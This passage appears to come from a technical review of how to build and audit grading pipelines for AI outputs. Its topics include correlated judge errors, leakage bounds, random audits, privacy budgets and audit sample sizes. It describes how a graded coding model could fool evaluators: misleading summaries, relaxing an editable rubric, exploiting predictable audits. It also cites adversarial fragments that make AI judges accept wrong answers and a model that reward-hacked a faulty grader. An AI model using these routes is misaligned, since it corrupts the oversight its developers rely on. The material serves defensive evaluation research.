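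Designers can get past this by making an assumption about how the sources depend on each other. In *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019) assume that each source depends directly on only a few others, and infer which ones from unlabelled votes. Their method beat models that assumed independence by up to 4.64 points on F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. However, their guarantee of a unique answer doesn't cover a hybrid label with four components, because it also requires at least 41 sources, even if no source depends on more than one other and all the sources are equally accurate and equally correlated.

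Modelling dependence wrongly can be worse than ignoring it. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, wrote 135 labelling functions that judged film reviews by single words or pairs of words. Many were related. For example, the function for "not worth" corrects the vote of the function for "worth". The researchers used the true labels to find the strongest dependencies and added them to the model in order of strength. The first 5 to 15 helped very slightly. Across this and a second dataset, adding more made the final classifier worse than if dependence had been ignored, by up to 8 points out of 100 on a standard measure of how well it ranked positive examples above negative ones. The researchers suspect that the sources were close to independent and that the larger models needed more data. They recommend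 keeping a small set of correct labels to compare models.

Subtil and colleagues found that a model that assumes independence overestimates the accuracy of medical tests that err together, while a model that assumes positive dependence underestimates the accuracy of independent tests by a similar amount. Always choosing the more complicated model is therefore not a safe default for a designer.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

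Designers can also calculate the worst case for the label's error instead of a single estimate. To do this, Mazzetto and colleagues use a few correct labels to estimate how often each source is wrong, and many unlabelled cases to estimate how often each pair of sources disagrees.

In the three-source example where sources 1 and 2 share errors, each source makes 20 mistakes in 100 changes, for a total of 60. The pairs disagree on 20, 32 and 32 changes, which adds up to 84 disagreements. Each split vote produces two disagreements, so the vote splits on 84 / 2 = 42 changes. Every split vote contains at least one mistake, which leaves 18 of the 60 mistakes. A wrong majority uses at least one of those 18, since a split vote needs a second mistake to be wrong and a unanimous vote needs three. The majority is therefore wrong on at most 18% of changes, however the sources' errors depend on one another.

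The real figure is 14%, but the method that assumed independence estimated 7%. Without the data on disagreements, the best available limit for the majority would have been 30%. Mazzetto and colleagues show that, for three equally accurate sources that disagree at equal rates, the majority is guaranteed to do at least as well as a single source only if each pair's disagreement rate is at least 4/3 of a single source's error rate.

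The limit is sensitive to the measured error rates. If each source were really wrong on 25% of changes, there would be 75 mistakes and the limit would rise from 18% to 33%. To measure an accuracy of 80% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs correct labels for about 250 changes, chosen at random from cases like the ones it will grade.

Mazzetto and colleagues tested the approach on 45 tasks of telling two animal species apart. The sources were classifiers trained on other species to detect attributes such as stripes or flippers. On the nine tasks with the weakest sources, their best method was 85.5% accurate, compared with 80.0% for a version of Dawid–Skene, which assumes independence, that used the same labels. Assuming independence did little harm on the nine tasks with the strongest sources, where Dawid–Skene was marginally ahead, at 99.0% to 98.8%.

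#### Reporting a range

The same reasoning can bound the accuracy of a single new source. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) uses partial identification, which reports every value that fits the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose a reference test is 90% accurate for both ill and healthy people, and a new test agrees with it 90% of the time, equally often on positive and negative results. If the disagreements are exactly the reference's mistakes, the new test is perfect. If they all fall on cases the reference got right, the new test repeats the reference's mistakes and makes an equal number of its own, so it is 80% accurate. The new test's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

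Assuming a direction of dependence narrows the range. Suppose that whenever the reference is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. Then the new test shares at least half of the reference's mistakes, and the range becomes 80% to 90%. Obradović considers this plausible when two tests use the same kind of sample, since both will miss an infection if the swab picked up no virus. Two AI judges that read the same misleading summary are a similar case.

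The method gave a much higher estimate of the infections missed by a widely used rapid test for COVID-19. In the final results of the study behind its emergency authorization, the test missed 15.4% of the infections that the laboratory reference test found. Assuming that the reference test detects 90% of infections and gives no false alarms, Obradović estimates that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections.

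These ranges require at least an approximate figure for the reference's accuracy. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids this requirement by considering every evaluation of a group of AI judges that is logically consistent with their votes, including those in which the judges' errors are correlated. But if two judges always agree, their votes are consistent with both being right every time or both being wrong every time, and ruling out either possibility requires further information.

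### Contradictions that prove a shared error

Logic can reveal some shared errors without correct labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens, which the researchers call the consistency floor, is a lower limit on how often the models share an error. Computing it requires no assumption about whether the models' errors are dependent.

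In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim. The floor counts only those 6 shared errors, so it is 6% when the true rate of shared errors is 10%. In each of the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent and have the same form as a correct model's.

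If both models flip a pair in the same way, their verdicts alone cannot reveal the error, because swapping which claim is true would turn the shared error into a shared correct answer without changing any verdict. Gorbett and colleagues use this argument to prove that the floor is the highest lower limit anyone can guarantee from the verdicts alone. The lowest guaranteed upper limit is the rate at which both models accept the same claim. For the models' yes-or-no answers, the median of this rate ranged from 71% to 94% across the four datasets, while the real rate of shared errors was 2% to 33%.

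The floor's usefulness depends on what kind of mistakes the models make. It certified 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the yes-or-no answers, but largely because the models answered yes too readily, which often made their answers contradictory. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the floor certified 30% to 78%. The share was much lower for some of the probes, the classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, both average-difference probes had flipped the pair in 73% of their shared errors, and the floor certified only 5%. These probes were trained on both claims in each pair, which pushed them toward consistent answers. When the researchers trained them on only one claim from each pair, the floor certified 20%.

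A low floor therefore doesn't show that two judges rarely share errors, because they may just rarely contradict themselves. The pairs must also be genuine opposites. If both claims in a pair are true, two accurate judges will accept both, and the method will count a shared error that doesn't exist.

In the coding example, a team could ask two AI judges whether a change meets the specification and, separately, whether the change violates it. Judges that say yes to both questions must have made a mistake. But if both have misread the specification in the same way, they will answer yes to the first and no to the second, as they would for a correct change. To catch that error, the team needs a verdict from someone who has read the specification correctly.

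## How can independence between the parts be built in?

Votes alone can't reliably separate accurate components from components that share mistakes, so designers also try to prevent dependence when they set up the grading. After presenting the two-bit counterexample, Della Penna recommends separate randomness, separate models and disjoint contexts, or else a joint audit. The word "independence" covers three different aims, though, and few measures serve all of them:

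- The graded party can't steer a component, except by doing better or worse work.
- The components don't pass information to one another.
- The components don't make the same mistakes.

Lemma 2, which adds up leakages, can hold even when components make the same mistakes. Suppose a specification allows refunds "within 30 days", and the hidden tests and the peer both always wrongly treat day 30 as too late. For a given change, neither verdict varies, so the components are conditionally independent and the leakage bound holds, but both pass every change that wrongly refuses refunds on day 30.

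### Separating the components

The table applies Della Penna's measures to the coding example, along with a frozen rubric.

| Measure | In the coding example | Steering | Passing information | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The coding model can't read or edit the tests | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
| Frozen rubric | The peer and the auditor use coding standards saved before the work began | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
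| Disjoint contexts | The peer reads the code but not the test results, the auditor's notes or the model's summary | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces those that come from shared material |
| Separate randomness | The test inputs, the audit sample and the peer's answers come from separate random draws | No effect | Reduces | Reduces only chance mistakes |
| Separate models | Different models write the code, write the tests and review the change | Reduces a judge's preference for its own output | Reduces | Reduces somewhat |
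| Leave-one-out labels | Each reviewer's grade depends only on the other reviewers' reports | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
| Cross-fitting | One group of reviewers decides whether to accept a change, and another group's reports grade them | Reduces | Reduces | No effect |

Tests stay hidden from a model only if their results are hidden too, because a model that can resubmit after every verdict can work out what the tests check from the pattern of passes and failures.

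Separate randomness matters because a shared random draw can make otherwise unrelated components dependent. Suppose one random number determines both the test inputs and which changes the auditor opens. Each selection looks random on its own, but the changes that get the easiest inputs may also be the ones that nobody audits.

With disjoint contexts, the peer may miss a bug that it would have found if it had seen a failing test. If the peer needs the test results, the designer can treat the tests and the peer as one component and measure the leakage of their joint verdicts. Lemma 2 then requires independence only between this combined component and the others.

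Two systems can also be separate in some respects and not in others. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a scale from 0 to 3 for how separate an AI auditor is from the AI system it audits. The scale can also serve as a checklist for two components of a label. At grade 0, the two share a model, prompts, tools and hosting. At grade 1, the model version differs but they still share tools, safety filters or hosting. At grade 2, the model family, vendor and tools all differ. Grade 3 requires no shared learned components, separate routes for getting data, and deterministic checks, which give the same result whoever runs them. If a vendor won't disclose what a system is built from, the grade can't exceed 1.

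Hidden tests are deterministic checks, but they can still share sources of error with an AI reviewer. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a deterministic check inherits any fault in a data feed it shares with the AI system. The people who wrote the check may also have made the same error about the specification as the people who configured the AI. The scale records what two systems share, not how often they fail together, and the paper's failure rates are based on assumed values rather than measurements.

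### How a shared summary or an editable rubric undoes the separation

Separate models and random draws don't help much if every grader reads the same misleading text. Della Penna notes that calling two model runs "decision" and "evaluation" doesn't separate them if the evaluator receives the graded report, a summary of it, or a rubric that the report can influence.

Suppose the peer and the auditor each pass 10% of bad changes when they read only the code. Their mistakes are independent, so 1% of bad changes get past both. Now suppose the coding model attaches a misleading summary to one bad change in five, and each reviewer, still deciding separately, passes those changes with probability 0.6. Each reviewer then passes 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20% of bad changes, and 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 8% get past both. That is eight times the earlier 1%, and twice the 4% that would get past both if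 their mistakes were still independent at the new error rates.

An editable rubric can also undermine independence. Many software projects keep their coding standards in a file beside the code. If the model's change also relaxes a rule in that file, the peer and the auditor will both apply the relaxed rule, although they never communicate. The team can prevent this by saving a copy of the file before work begins and grading against that copy. If the team also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the copy before work begins, anyone can check later that the copy is unchanged.

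A neutral third model could write the summary instead. This makes steering harder, but both reviewers will miss anything the summary leaves out. Della Penna proposes converting each report into a standard record of its claims and sources, so that reports with the same content produce the same record, however persuasively they are written. The conversion can lose useful nuance, and components that use the record will share any mistakes in it.

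### Why two prompts to one model are not two sources

Two runs of one model with different prompts depend on the same training, so their verdicts can share misconceptions even if neither run has access to the other's output. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured how often a verdict changes when one part of the set-up changes. Ten judge models, given the correct answers, marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions. Each judge used three prompts, each at two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 set-ups.

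| What changed | Verdicts that changed, all 600 answers | Verdicts that changed, 47 ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Prompt | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |

On the 47 ambiguous answers, where fewer than 90% of the set-ups agreed, a second prompt repeated the first verdict much more often than a second model did. But a changed verdict is not necessarily independent of the first. The researchers chose these answers because the judges disagreed about them, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary cases.

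Changing a judge's prompt can shift its bias, but it doesn't add a second source. Accepted wrong answers made up 81% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest, while accuracy barely changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash was lenient under every prompt, with accepted wrong answers making up at least 96.6% of its errors. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judge may have favoured its own family. This is a reason to choose a judge from a different developer than the graded model's.

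Other studies have found more benefit from varying the prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), combining verdicts from five rewordings of a prompt improved reliability more than combining different models, but the study warns that verdicts from one model may not be conditionally independent given the correct label. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared twelve repeats of the best single prompt with a set of prompts that each checked a different aspect of a proof. The varied prompts did better, but putting all the checks into one prompt gave no such gain.

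These results are compatible with blind spots shared across prompts. Rewording a prompt averages out a model's sensitivity to wording, and prompting it about a different aspect of the work changes the question. Neither corrects a mistake the model makes under every prompt. A team can therefore benefit from asking one model about security and then about readability, but it shouldn't multiply the two error rates as if they were independent.

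Agreement between runs can make the problem harder to notice. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a new panel's unanimous predictions matched those of an earlier panel on all 31 tests they had in common, although the panels differed in size and background information. On the 33 tests where the new panel was unanimous, it agreed with the real outcomes slightly less often than chance would predict, though the sample is small.

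Using people instead of AI doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. In the same report, 15 human experts predicted test results. They agreed with one another far more than chance would predict, but their predictions matched the real outcomes no better than chance. Their 15 opinions carried about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

### Grading reviewers by other reviewers' reports

A company may also want to grade its reviewers and pay them for accurate reports. If a reviewer's report helps determine the label, the report is partly graded against itself. A leave-one-out label avoids this by using only the other reviewers' reports.

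Della Penna shows that leave-one-out labels can also give much stronger incentives. Suppose five reviewers each judge a change correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If payments depend only on the majority verdict and the truth, a reviewer's report can change the verdict only when the other four split two against two, which happens 15% of the time. So with payments between 0 and 1, an honest report can earn at most 0.15 more than a false one.

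Suppose instead that each reviewer earns 1 for matching the majority of the others, with a coin toss to break ties. That majority is right 89.6% of the time, and reviewers earn 0.48 more on average by reporting honestly than by reporting the opposite. The gap between the two schemes grows with the number of reviewers. With 21 reviewers, honest reporting raises a reviewer's average earnings by at most 0.002 under the first scheme and by about 0.60 under the second.

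The designer should keep a reviewer's report from affecting its own label, but the label must still depend on something the reviewer knows, namely the facts that all the reviewers are describing. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reward honest grading with a leave-one-out score. The score was independent of the grader's own information, so giving the same grade every time earned at least as much reward as grading honestly.

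*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses this connection to evaluate language models. It scores one model's answer by how much it helps an "expert" model predict a third model's answer to the same question. The idea is that honest, informative answers are more useful for predicting what others will say.

Leave-one-out labels don't prevent collusion. If every reviewer passes every change, they all match the majority and earn full payment. One company could also run several reviewer accounts, so a label that leaves out one account could still include the company's others.

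#### Cross-fitting

With leave-one-out labels, the same reports may be used both to decide whether to accept a change and to grade the reviewers, so a stray mistake in one report can affect both. Cross-fitting assigns the two jobs to different groups and rotates them. With six reviewers, for example, the first three might decide whether to accept a change and be graded against the reports of the other three. The groups would then swap roles for the next change. Della Penna takes the idea from statistics, where researchers split their data so that no observation affects the estimate used to evaluate it.

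Cross-fitting leaves fewer reports for each job. If every reviewer is right 80% of the time, a label from three reviewers is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 94.2% for a leave-one-out label from five. The advantage of honesty falls from 0.53 to 0.48, and the decision is based on three reports instead of six. Cross-fitting also doesn't help if all six reviewers misread the specification, because the second group will confirm the first group's mistake.

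#### Shared and distinct references

Two scores can also become related because they use the same comparison group. Suppose a team ranks a change against 63 others, once by test results and once by the peer's opinion. If the group happens to contain many changes that are weak on both measures, the change will rank high on both. A different group might give the same change two low ranks.

Ni, Medda and Okhrati (2026), in *When a High Score Is an Illusion*, simulated this problem for forecasts. They ranked each item's forecast and its outcome against other items, then tested whether the two ranks were related after controlling for the item's category. In the simulated data, the forecast contained no information about the outcome beyond what the category provided. A test at the 5% level should therefore find a relationship in about 50 of 1,000 simulated panels.

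| Rows used to learn the category averages | False findings with shared references | False findings with distinct references |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 402 | 41 |
| 32 | 677 | 527 |

The comparison is fair because both methods used the same simulated panels. With 8,192 rows, the shared-reference result matches the paper's formula, which predicts about 405 false findings. But distinct references removed only the error from reusing the comparison group. With 32 rows, the category averages were inaccurate, and both methods usually failed.

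The added relationship was also very weak, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.01 between the ranks. It caused so many false findings because each panel pooled 25,600 items. Sharing a comparison group of this size would hardly affect any single label, but it could mislead a team that tests for dependence across thousands of cases. The simulation didn't involve payments or AI judges.

Distinct references are not always better than shared ones. Ni and colleagues assume that each comparison group is a fresh random sample, but they also prove that if the same peers serve every time and differ from one another, shared references can be unbiased while distinct ones introduce a bias. A team with a permanent panel of reviewers therefore can't assume that giving each score its own reviewers will remove the error.

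### Random audits

A designer can sometimes replace the whole label instead of preventing every kind of influence. In Della Penna's Proposition 8, the reference label decides the payment with probability p, and the operational label decides it otherwise. This reduces leakage from ε to (1 − p)ε. If the operational label passes a change with probability 0.70 and the reference label passes it with probability 0.50, the leakage is 0.20. With p = 0.5, the change passes with probability 0.60, so the leakage falls to 0.10.

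In a random audit, the reference procedure produces the entire label, whereas the spot audit in the coding example supplies only one of four components. A random audit therefore reduces leakage regardless of how the leakage arose. In the two-bit counterexample, auditing half the cases would cut the leakage from 0.5 to 0.25.

The designer can calculate how many audits are enough. To guarantee honesty, the honest margin must again exceed the outside interest D plus 2L times the leakage, which is now (1 − p)ε. Suppose the margin is 0.3, D is 0.1, L is 1 and ε is 0.2. Without audits, the margin would have to exceed 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. With audits, the condition is:

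0.3 > 0.1 + 2 × (1 − p) × 0.2

This requires an audit rate p above 0.5. A lower rate still reduces leakage but doesn't guarantee honesty. If the pipeline's leakage were 0.11 instead of 0.2, auditing just over 9% of cases would be enough. A designer who knew nothing about the leakage could assume the maximum of 1 and audit just over 90%. When the honest margin is no larger than the outside interest, no audit rate guarantees honesty.

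These thresholds also limit how much is worth paying for other safeguards. If the reference procedure costs $100 a case and the ordinary pipeline $5, auditing half the cases costs an average of $52.50 a case. Any other method that brings leakage below 0.1 for less is a better buy.

The graded party must not be able to predict or influence which cases the team audits. Suppose a team audits the 60% of changes that touch security code. The coding model can then be honest about those and mislead the graders about the rest, where the leakage is still 0.2. The team should instead choose changes by lottery after the model submits its work, using a source of randomness that neither side controls, such as a public service that publishes random numbers at fixed times.

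One way to reduce the work might be to run both procedures on a few random cases and fine the graded party whenever the labels differ. Della Penna warns that the labels can differ by chance, so the fines would also fall on honest reports. Random audits also can't correct mistakes in the reference procedure. If it misreads the specification, auditing every case will repeat that error more consistently.

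### Limiting how much any report can matter

Audits of past cases can show that a pipeline leaks, but Della Penna argues that when many labels are possible, no practical sample can prove that leakage is below a small limit. A guarantee has to come from how the pipeline works. Differential privacy, a method developed for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person, can provide one. Della Penna uses it to limit the effect of the graded party's report.

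A pipeline meets a privacy budget of δ if replacing any report with any other multiplies the probability of each label by at most e^δ, where e is about 2.718. With a budget of 0.05, the largest allowed multiplier is about 1.05. If one report gives a pass probability of 0.50, every other report must give one between about 0.476 and 0.524.

Proposition 10 uses this limit to bound leakage, measured relative to the same pipeline with a fixed placeholder in place of the report. The leakage is at most 1 − e^(−δ), which is about 0.049 for a budget of δ = 0.05.

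Budgets add even when later stages depend on earlier ones. Suppose each of four stages has a budget of 0.05, whatever the earlier stages produced. Each stage then multiplies the probability of a result by at most e^0.05, so together they multiply the probability of any combination of results by at most (e^0.05)^4 = e^0.2. The hybrid label therefore leaks at most 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.181.

The two-bit counterexample can't meet any such limit. When C1 is 0, C2 is never 1 under an honest report and always 1 under a deviation, and no multiplier can raise a probability of 0 to 1.

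The guarantee doesn't cover a bias that is present whatever the report contains, because the placeholder version has the same bias. If the placeholder version differs from the agreed procedure by a total variation distance of 0.03, the designer must add 0.03 to the bound. The budget must apply to the model's account of its work, not to the code, because a label that hardly depended on the code couldn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

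#### What the noise costs

One way to meet a budget is to add random noise. Della Penna leaves the resulting loss of accuracy to future work, but standard results give it in simple cases. For a pass-or-fail label, the usual method is randomised response, which keeps the true label with probability e^δ / (1 + e^δ) and reverses it otherwise.

| Budget δ | True label kept | Remaining difference between a certain pass and a certain fail | Largest possible leakage |
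|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With a budget of 0.1, a change that should certainly pass does so 52.5% of the time, and one that should certainly fail passes 47.5% of the time. A team would need at least about 400 times as many labels to measure a difference in quality as precisely as before.

The last two columns are equal because the noise weakens honest evidence and manipulation by the same factor. Suppose the honest margin is 0.3, below the required 0.4, and the leakage is 0.2. Suppose also that every report would earn the same on average if the label were a fair coin. At a budget of 0.1, the noise reduces the margin to 0.015 and the leakage to 0.01. The required margin is now 0.02, so the scheme still fails. An outside interest makes the problem worse, because the noise doesn't reduce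 it. Adding noise to the finished label therefore limits how far anyone can move it, but can't by itself make honest reporting the best choice.

#### Where to put the noise

The designer can lose less information by adding noise only to the components that depend on the report. Suppose the payment is the average of the four component scores in the coding example, and only the peer reads the model's summary. The other three components have a budget of zero for any given change, so they need no noise. If all four are equally informative and the peer's verdict gets randomised response with a budget of 0.1, the average keeps 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 76% of its information about quality. A finished pass-or-fail label with the same noise added keeps only 5%.

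This works only if the other components don't see the peer's original verdict. They may use the noisy version, because further processing can't undo the protection. If the peer can do its job without the summary, withholding it is better because that closes the same route without adding noise.

The noise can also be small when the report is one of many inputs to an average. Suppose the passing mark depends on the average score of 1,000 submissions, each between 0 and 1. Changing one score moves the average by at most 0.001. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, meets a budget of 0.1 by adding noise with an average size of 0.01. With ten submissions, the noise would average 1 in size, as large as the whole scale.

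This noise doesn't prevent components from sharing mistakes or copying each other. If neither the tests nor the peer uses the model's summary, both have a budget of zero for any given change, even if both reflect the same misreading of the specification. The peer could also copy the test results word for word and still meet the limit.

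## How is a hybrid label audited as a whole, and does the audit survive training?

Separate models and separate contexts make dependence between components less likely but don't rule it out. Della Penna instead proposes auditing the components together. A team can compare only the final label with the reference label. It can compare each component with its reference version among cases where the earlier components took the same values. Or it can compare how often each combination of component values occurs under the hybrid and reference procedures.

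### Three joint audits

The earlier figures for hidden tests and survival in use show how the audits differ. Multiplying them out gives these shares of changes:

| Result | Pipeline | Reference procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests and survives | 73.9% | 70.5% |
| Passes the tests, removed later | 10.1% | 11.5% |
| Fails the tests but survives | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| Fails the tests, removed later | 7.0% | 8.8% |

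Only the top row is more common in the pipeline than under the reference procedure, by 3.4 percentage points, so the distance between the two joint distributions is 0.034. An audit of the full joint distribution estimates this distance. A label computed from these two components by any fixed rule can leak at most that much.

Auditing each component given the earlier ones gave a bound of 0.045, which also covers every rule. The bound overstates the leakage here, but it shows where the leakage arises, with 0.02 from the tests and 0.025 from survival.

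An audit of the final label covers only the current rule for combining the components. If either component is enough for a pass, the label passes 93.0% of changes in the pipeline and 91.2% under the reference procedure, a leakage of 0.018. If the team later requires both, the leakage rises to 0.034, although neither component has changed. The label audit is still enough for setting payments under the current rule, and it would also detect the problem in the parity example.

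The label audit also takes by far the least work. The full joint distribution of K yes-or-no components has 2^K cells, one for each combination. Because their shares add up to 100%, the team has to estimate 2^K − 1 rates.

| Audit | Rules it covers | Rates to estimate, 4 components | Rates to estimate, 10 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final label | The present one | 1 | 1 |
| Each component given the earlier ones | All | 15 | 1,023 |
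| Full joint distribution | All | 15 | 1,023 |

The two detailed audits need the same number of rates unless the team knows that some components don't affect others.

With many cells, chance alone can look like leakage. Suppose the pipeline and the reference procedure are identical, all combinations are equally likely, and the team runs each procedure 4,800 times. The two samples will still differ by a total variation of about 0.008 for a pass-or-fail label, 0.03 for the joint distribution of four components, and 0.26 for the joint distribution of ten. The team would need about 72,000 runs of each procedure to reduce the four-component figure to 0.008.

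### Changing only the report

Della Penna proposes a paired design to test whether the graded party can steer the label. The team holds the decision, the other evidence and the outside data fixed, then varies, redacts or replaces the graded party's report and compares the resulting labels. In the coding example, the code, the decision to accept it and the other reviewers' notes stay the same, and only the model's summary changes.

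The replacement reports can test particular kinds of influence. One version might present the same facts in a different order or tone, and another might contain an instruction to the evaluator. Della Penna also suggests revealing the report to the evaluator gradually and plotting the honest margin against the estimated leakage, to see how close the loss comes to the theoretical maximum of 2Lε.

Li (2026, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*) applied a design of this kind to one common component, an AI judge of code. The experiment used patches that 21 coding agents had written for 100 real software issues. Three judges saw each patch with no closing message, with the agent's own closing message, and with a closing message the same agent had written for a different issue. The unrelated message served as a placebo, to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of having any message.

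The agents' own messages had no detectable effect on how often judges accepted bad patches, though Li had expected them to raise the rate. On patches that failed the project's tests, the acceptance rate changed by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three 95% intervals included zero, with upper ends between 1.0 and 3.5 points. The placebo had no detectable effect either.

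A large average effect is therefore unlikely for messages like these, but leakage concerns the worst scenario, not the average. For Gemini, the effect ranged from −20 to +11 points across agents. Li treats this variation as exploratory because each agent had few failed patches and there were many comparisons. The messages also came from ordinary leaderboard submissions, not from a search for text that sways these judges.

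An audit also needs to be tested. When Li sent the judges the same patch a second time, without any message, 8% to 12% of verdicts changed, so a changed verdict alone isn't evidence of influence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test that compares two samples from the same model, and describes an earlier method that also included positive controls, which are changes with a known effect. In an audit of a label, the null test would be to submit the same report twice. A positive control could be a report containing an instruction that the peer is known to obey, because an audit that misses this influence provides little evidence when it finds none in other reports.

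Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows what can happen without a matched comparison. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs by AI agents and tested whether a judge model with 14 billion parameters could find them. The judge received only the user's request and the agent's final reply, which four types of fault left unchanged, so it could not detect those faults. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs containing them, but flagged the original, correct runs just as often. Without the correct runs for comparison, those rates would have looked like partial success.

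### A reference made from the pipeline itself

Institutions that have never agreed on a reference procedure can still compare labels across reports. Suppose a change passes with probability 0.40, 0.50 or 0.60, depending on which of three summaries accompanies it. The largest gap between any two of these probabilities is 0.20. Della Penna calls this largest gap the intrinsic leakage, and it is defined without a reference procedure.

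Della Penna's Theorem 2 then uses the pipeline to build a reference label, called a ghost. The designer commits in advance to a distribution of substitute reports. To produce the ghost label, the pipeline draws a random substitute from this distribution and otherwise runs as usual, so the graded party's report has no direct influence on the label.

If the three summaries are equally likely substitutes, the ghost label passes the change with probability 0.50, and the real label leaks at most 0.10. If the substitute is always the least persuasive summary, the ghost label passes it with probability 0.40, and the leakage can reach 0.20. The leakage can't exceed the largest gap between reports, because the ghost label's distribution is an average of distributions that the pipeline produces.

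Any fixed pass probability is at least 0.10 away from at least one of 0.40 and 0.60. In general, every reference that is free of the report's influence leaves a leakage of at least half the largest gap, so the ghost's leakage is at most twice the lowest that any such reference could achieve.

The ghost, like the placeholder version used for privacy budgets, has the same bias as the pipeline wherever that bias is present regardless of what the report contains. A team with an agreed procedure should therefore compare the label with that procedure too.

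Leakage can also be defined equivalently in terms of money. Della Penna finds that, in simple settings with one adviser, the worst possible payment rule reduces the honest margin by L times the largest sum of the leakages of two different reports. With the ghost at 0.50, the least and most persuasive summaries each leak 0.10, so the worst rule removes 0.20 × L. An auditor can therefore look for leakage by searching for profitable misreports, without knowing how the pipeline works.

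### How many runs an audit needs

Suppose a team runs the pipeline n times with each of two reports, and about half the labels are passes. The standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is √(2 × 0.25/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Estimating the difference to within ±0.02 therefore takes:

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96/0.02)² ≈ 4,800 runs with each report

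Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of runs needed. A margin of ±0.01 takes about 19,200 runs, and ±0.05 takes about 770. Rates further from one half need fewer runs for the same margin. If about 90% of labels are passes, ±0.02 takes about 1,730 runs.

The team could still miss a small leak. With 4,800 runs per report, a true difference of 0.02 would be statistically significant only about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the sample size needed to reach a chosen power, which is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. Detecting a difference of 0.02 with 80% power requires about 9,800 runs per report.

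Testing many reports requires even more runs per report, because some differences will look significant by chance. If a team makes 20 comparisons and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the union bound allows 0.25% for each. Intervals of ±0.02 at that level require about 11,400 runs per report.

Running both reports on the same cases can greatly reduce the number of cases an audit needs. Cases where the two labels agree add nothing to the variation, so the number of pairs needed depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of cases, about 960 pairs give an interval of ±0.02. If they disagree as often as Li's judges changed their verdicts on a second reading, the same interval would take between about 730 and 1,100 pairs. Averaging repeated runs on each case also helps. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), it cuts the standard error of a paired comparison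 on an example test of 164 questions from about 4% to between 1% and 2%.

A comparison across many cases estimates only the average effect, though, in which opposite effects can cancel out. To measure leakage in one scenario, the team has to repeat that scenario many times.

### Why a clean audit is not a guarantee

If two reports on the same case give pass rates that differ by 0.05, beyond what chance could explain, the intrinsic leakage is at least 0.05, and leakage of at least 0.025 remains whatever reference is used. If the team finds no difference, it has learned only about the reports it tried. Leakage is a maximum over all reports and scenarios, so testing more of them can raise the estimate but can't rule out higher leakage from an untested report or scenario.

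A random sample of test reports can still miss the ones that sway the label. If none of 300 random reports sways it, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such reports would. But the graded party doesn't choose its report at random, and a model in training may find the reports in that 1%.

Some effective reports would occur to few testers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic graders. In one, AI judges approved answers consisting only of a colon. In another, researchers searched text that the judge itself was likely to produce. For 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset they tried, they found fragments that made the judge accept more than 90% of wrong answers.

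Labels with many possible values, such as a paragraph of text or a long list of scores, are harder still to audit, because the two procedures may differ in outcomes too rare to appear in the sample. An upper limit on leakage therefore has to come from the pipeline's design, for example from a privacy budget.

### Old audits and new models

Training changes which reports and answers the label has to handle. An unchanged grader can become less accurate if the model's outputs move toward cases the grader gets wrong.

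*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this with deliberate errors in the grading of arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi summarize the results. When the grader wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", the model finished training at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When it wrongly rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time its trigger appeared. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model produced it before training, and an audit that reports only an overall error rate doesn't measure either one.

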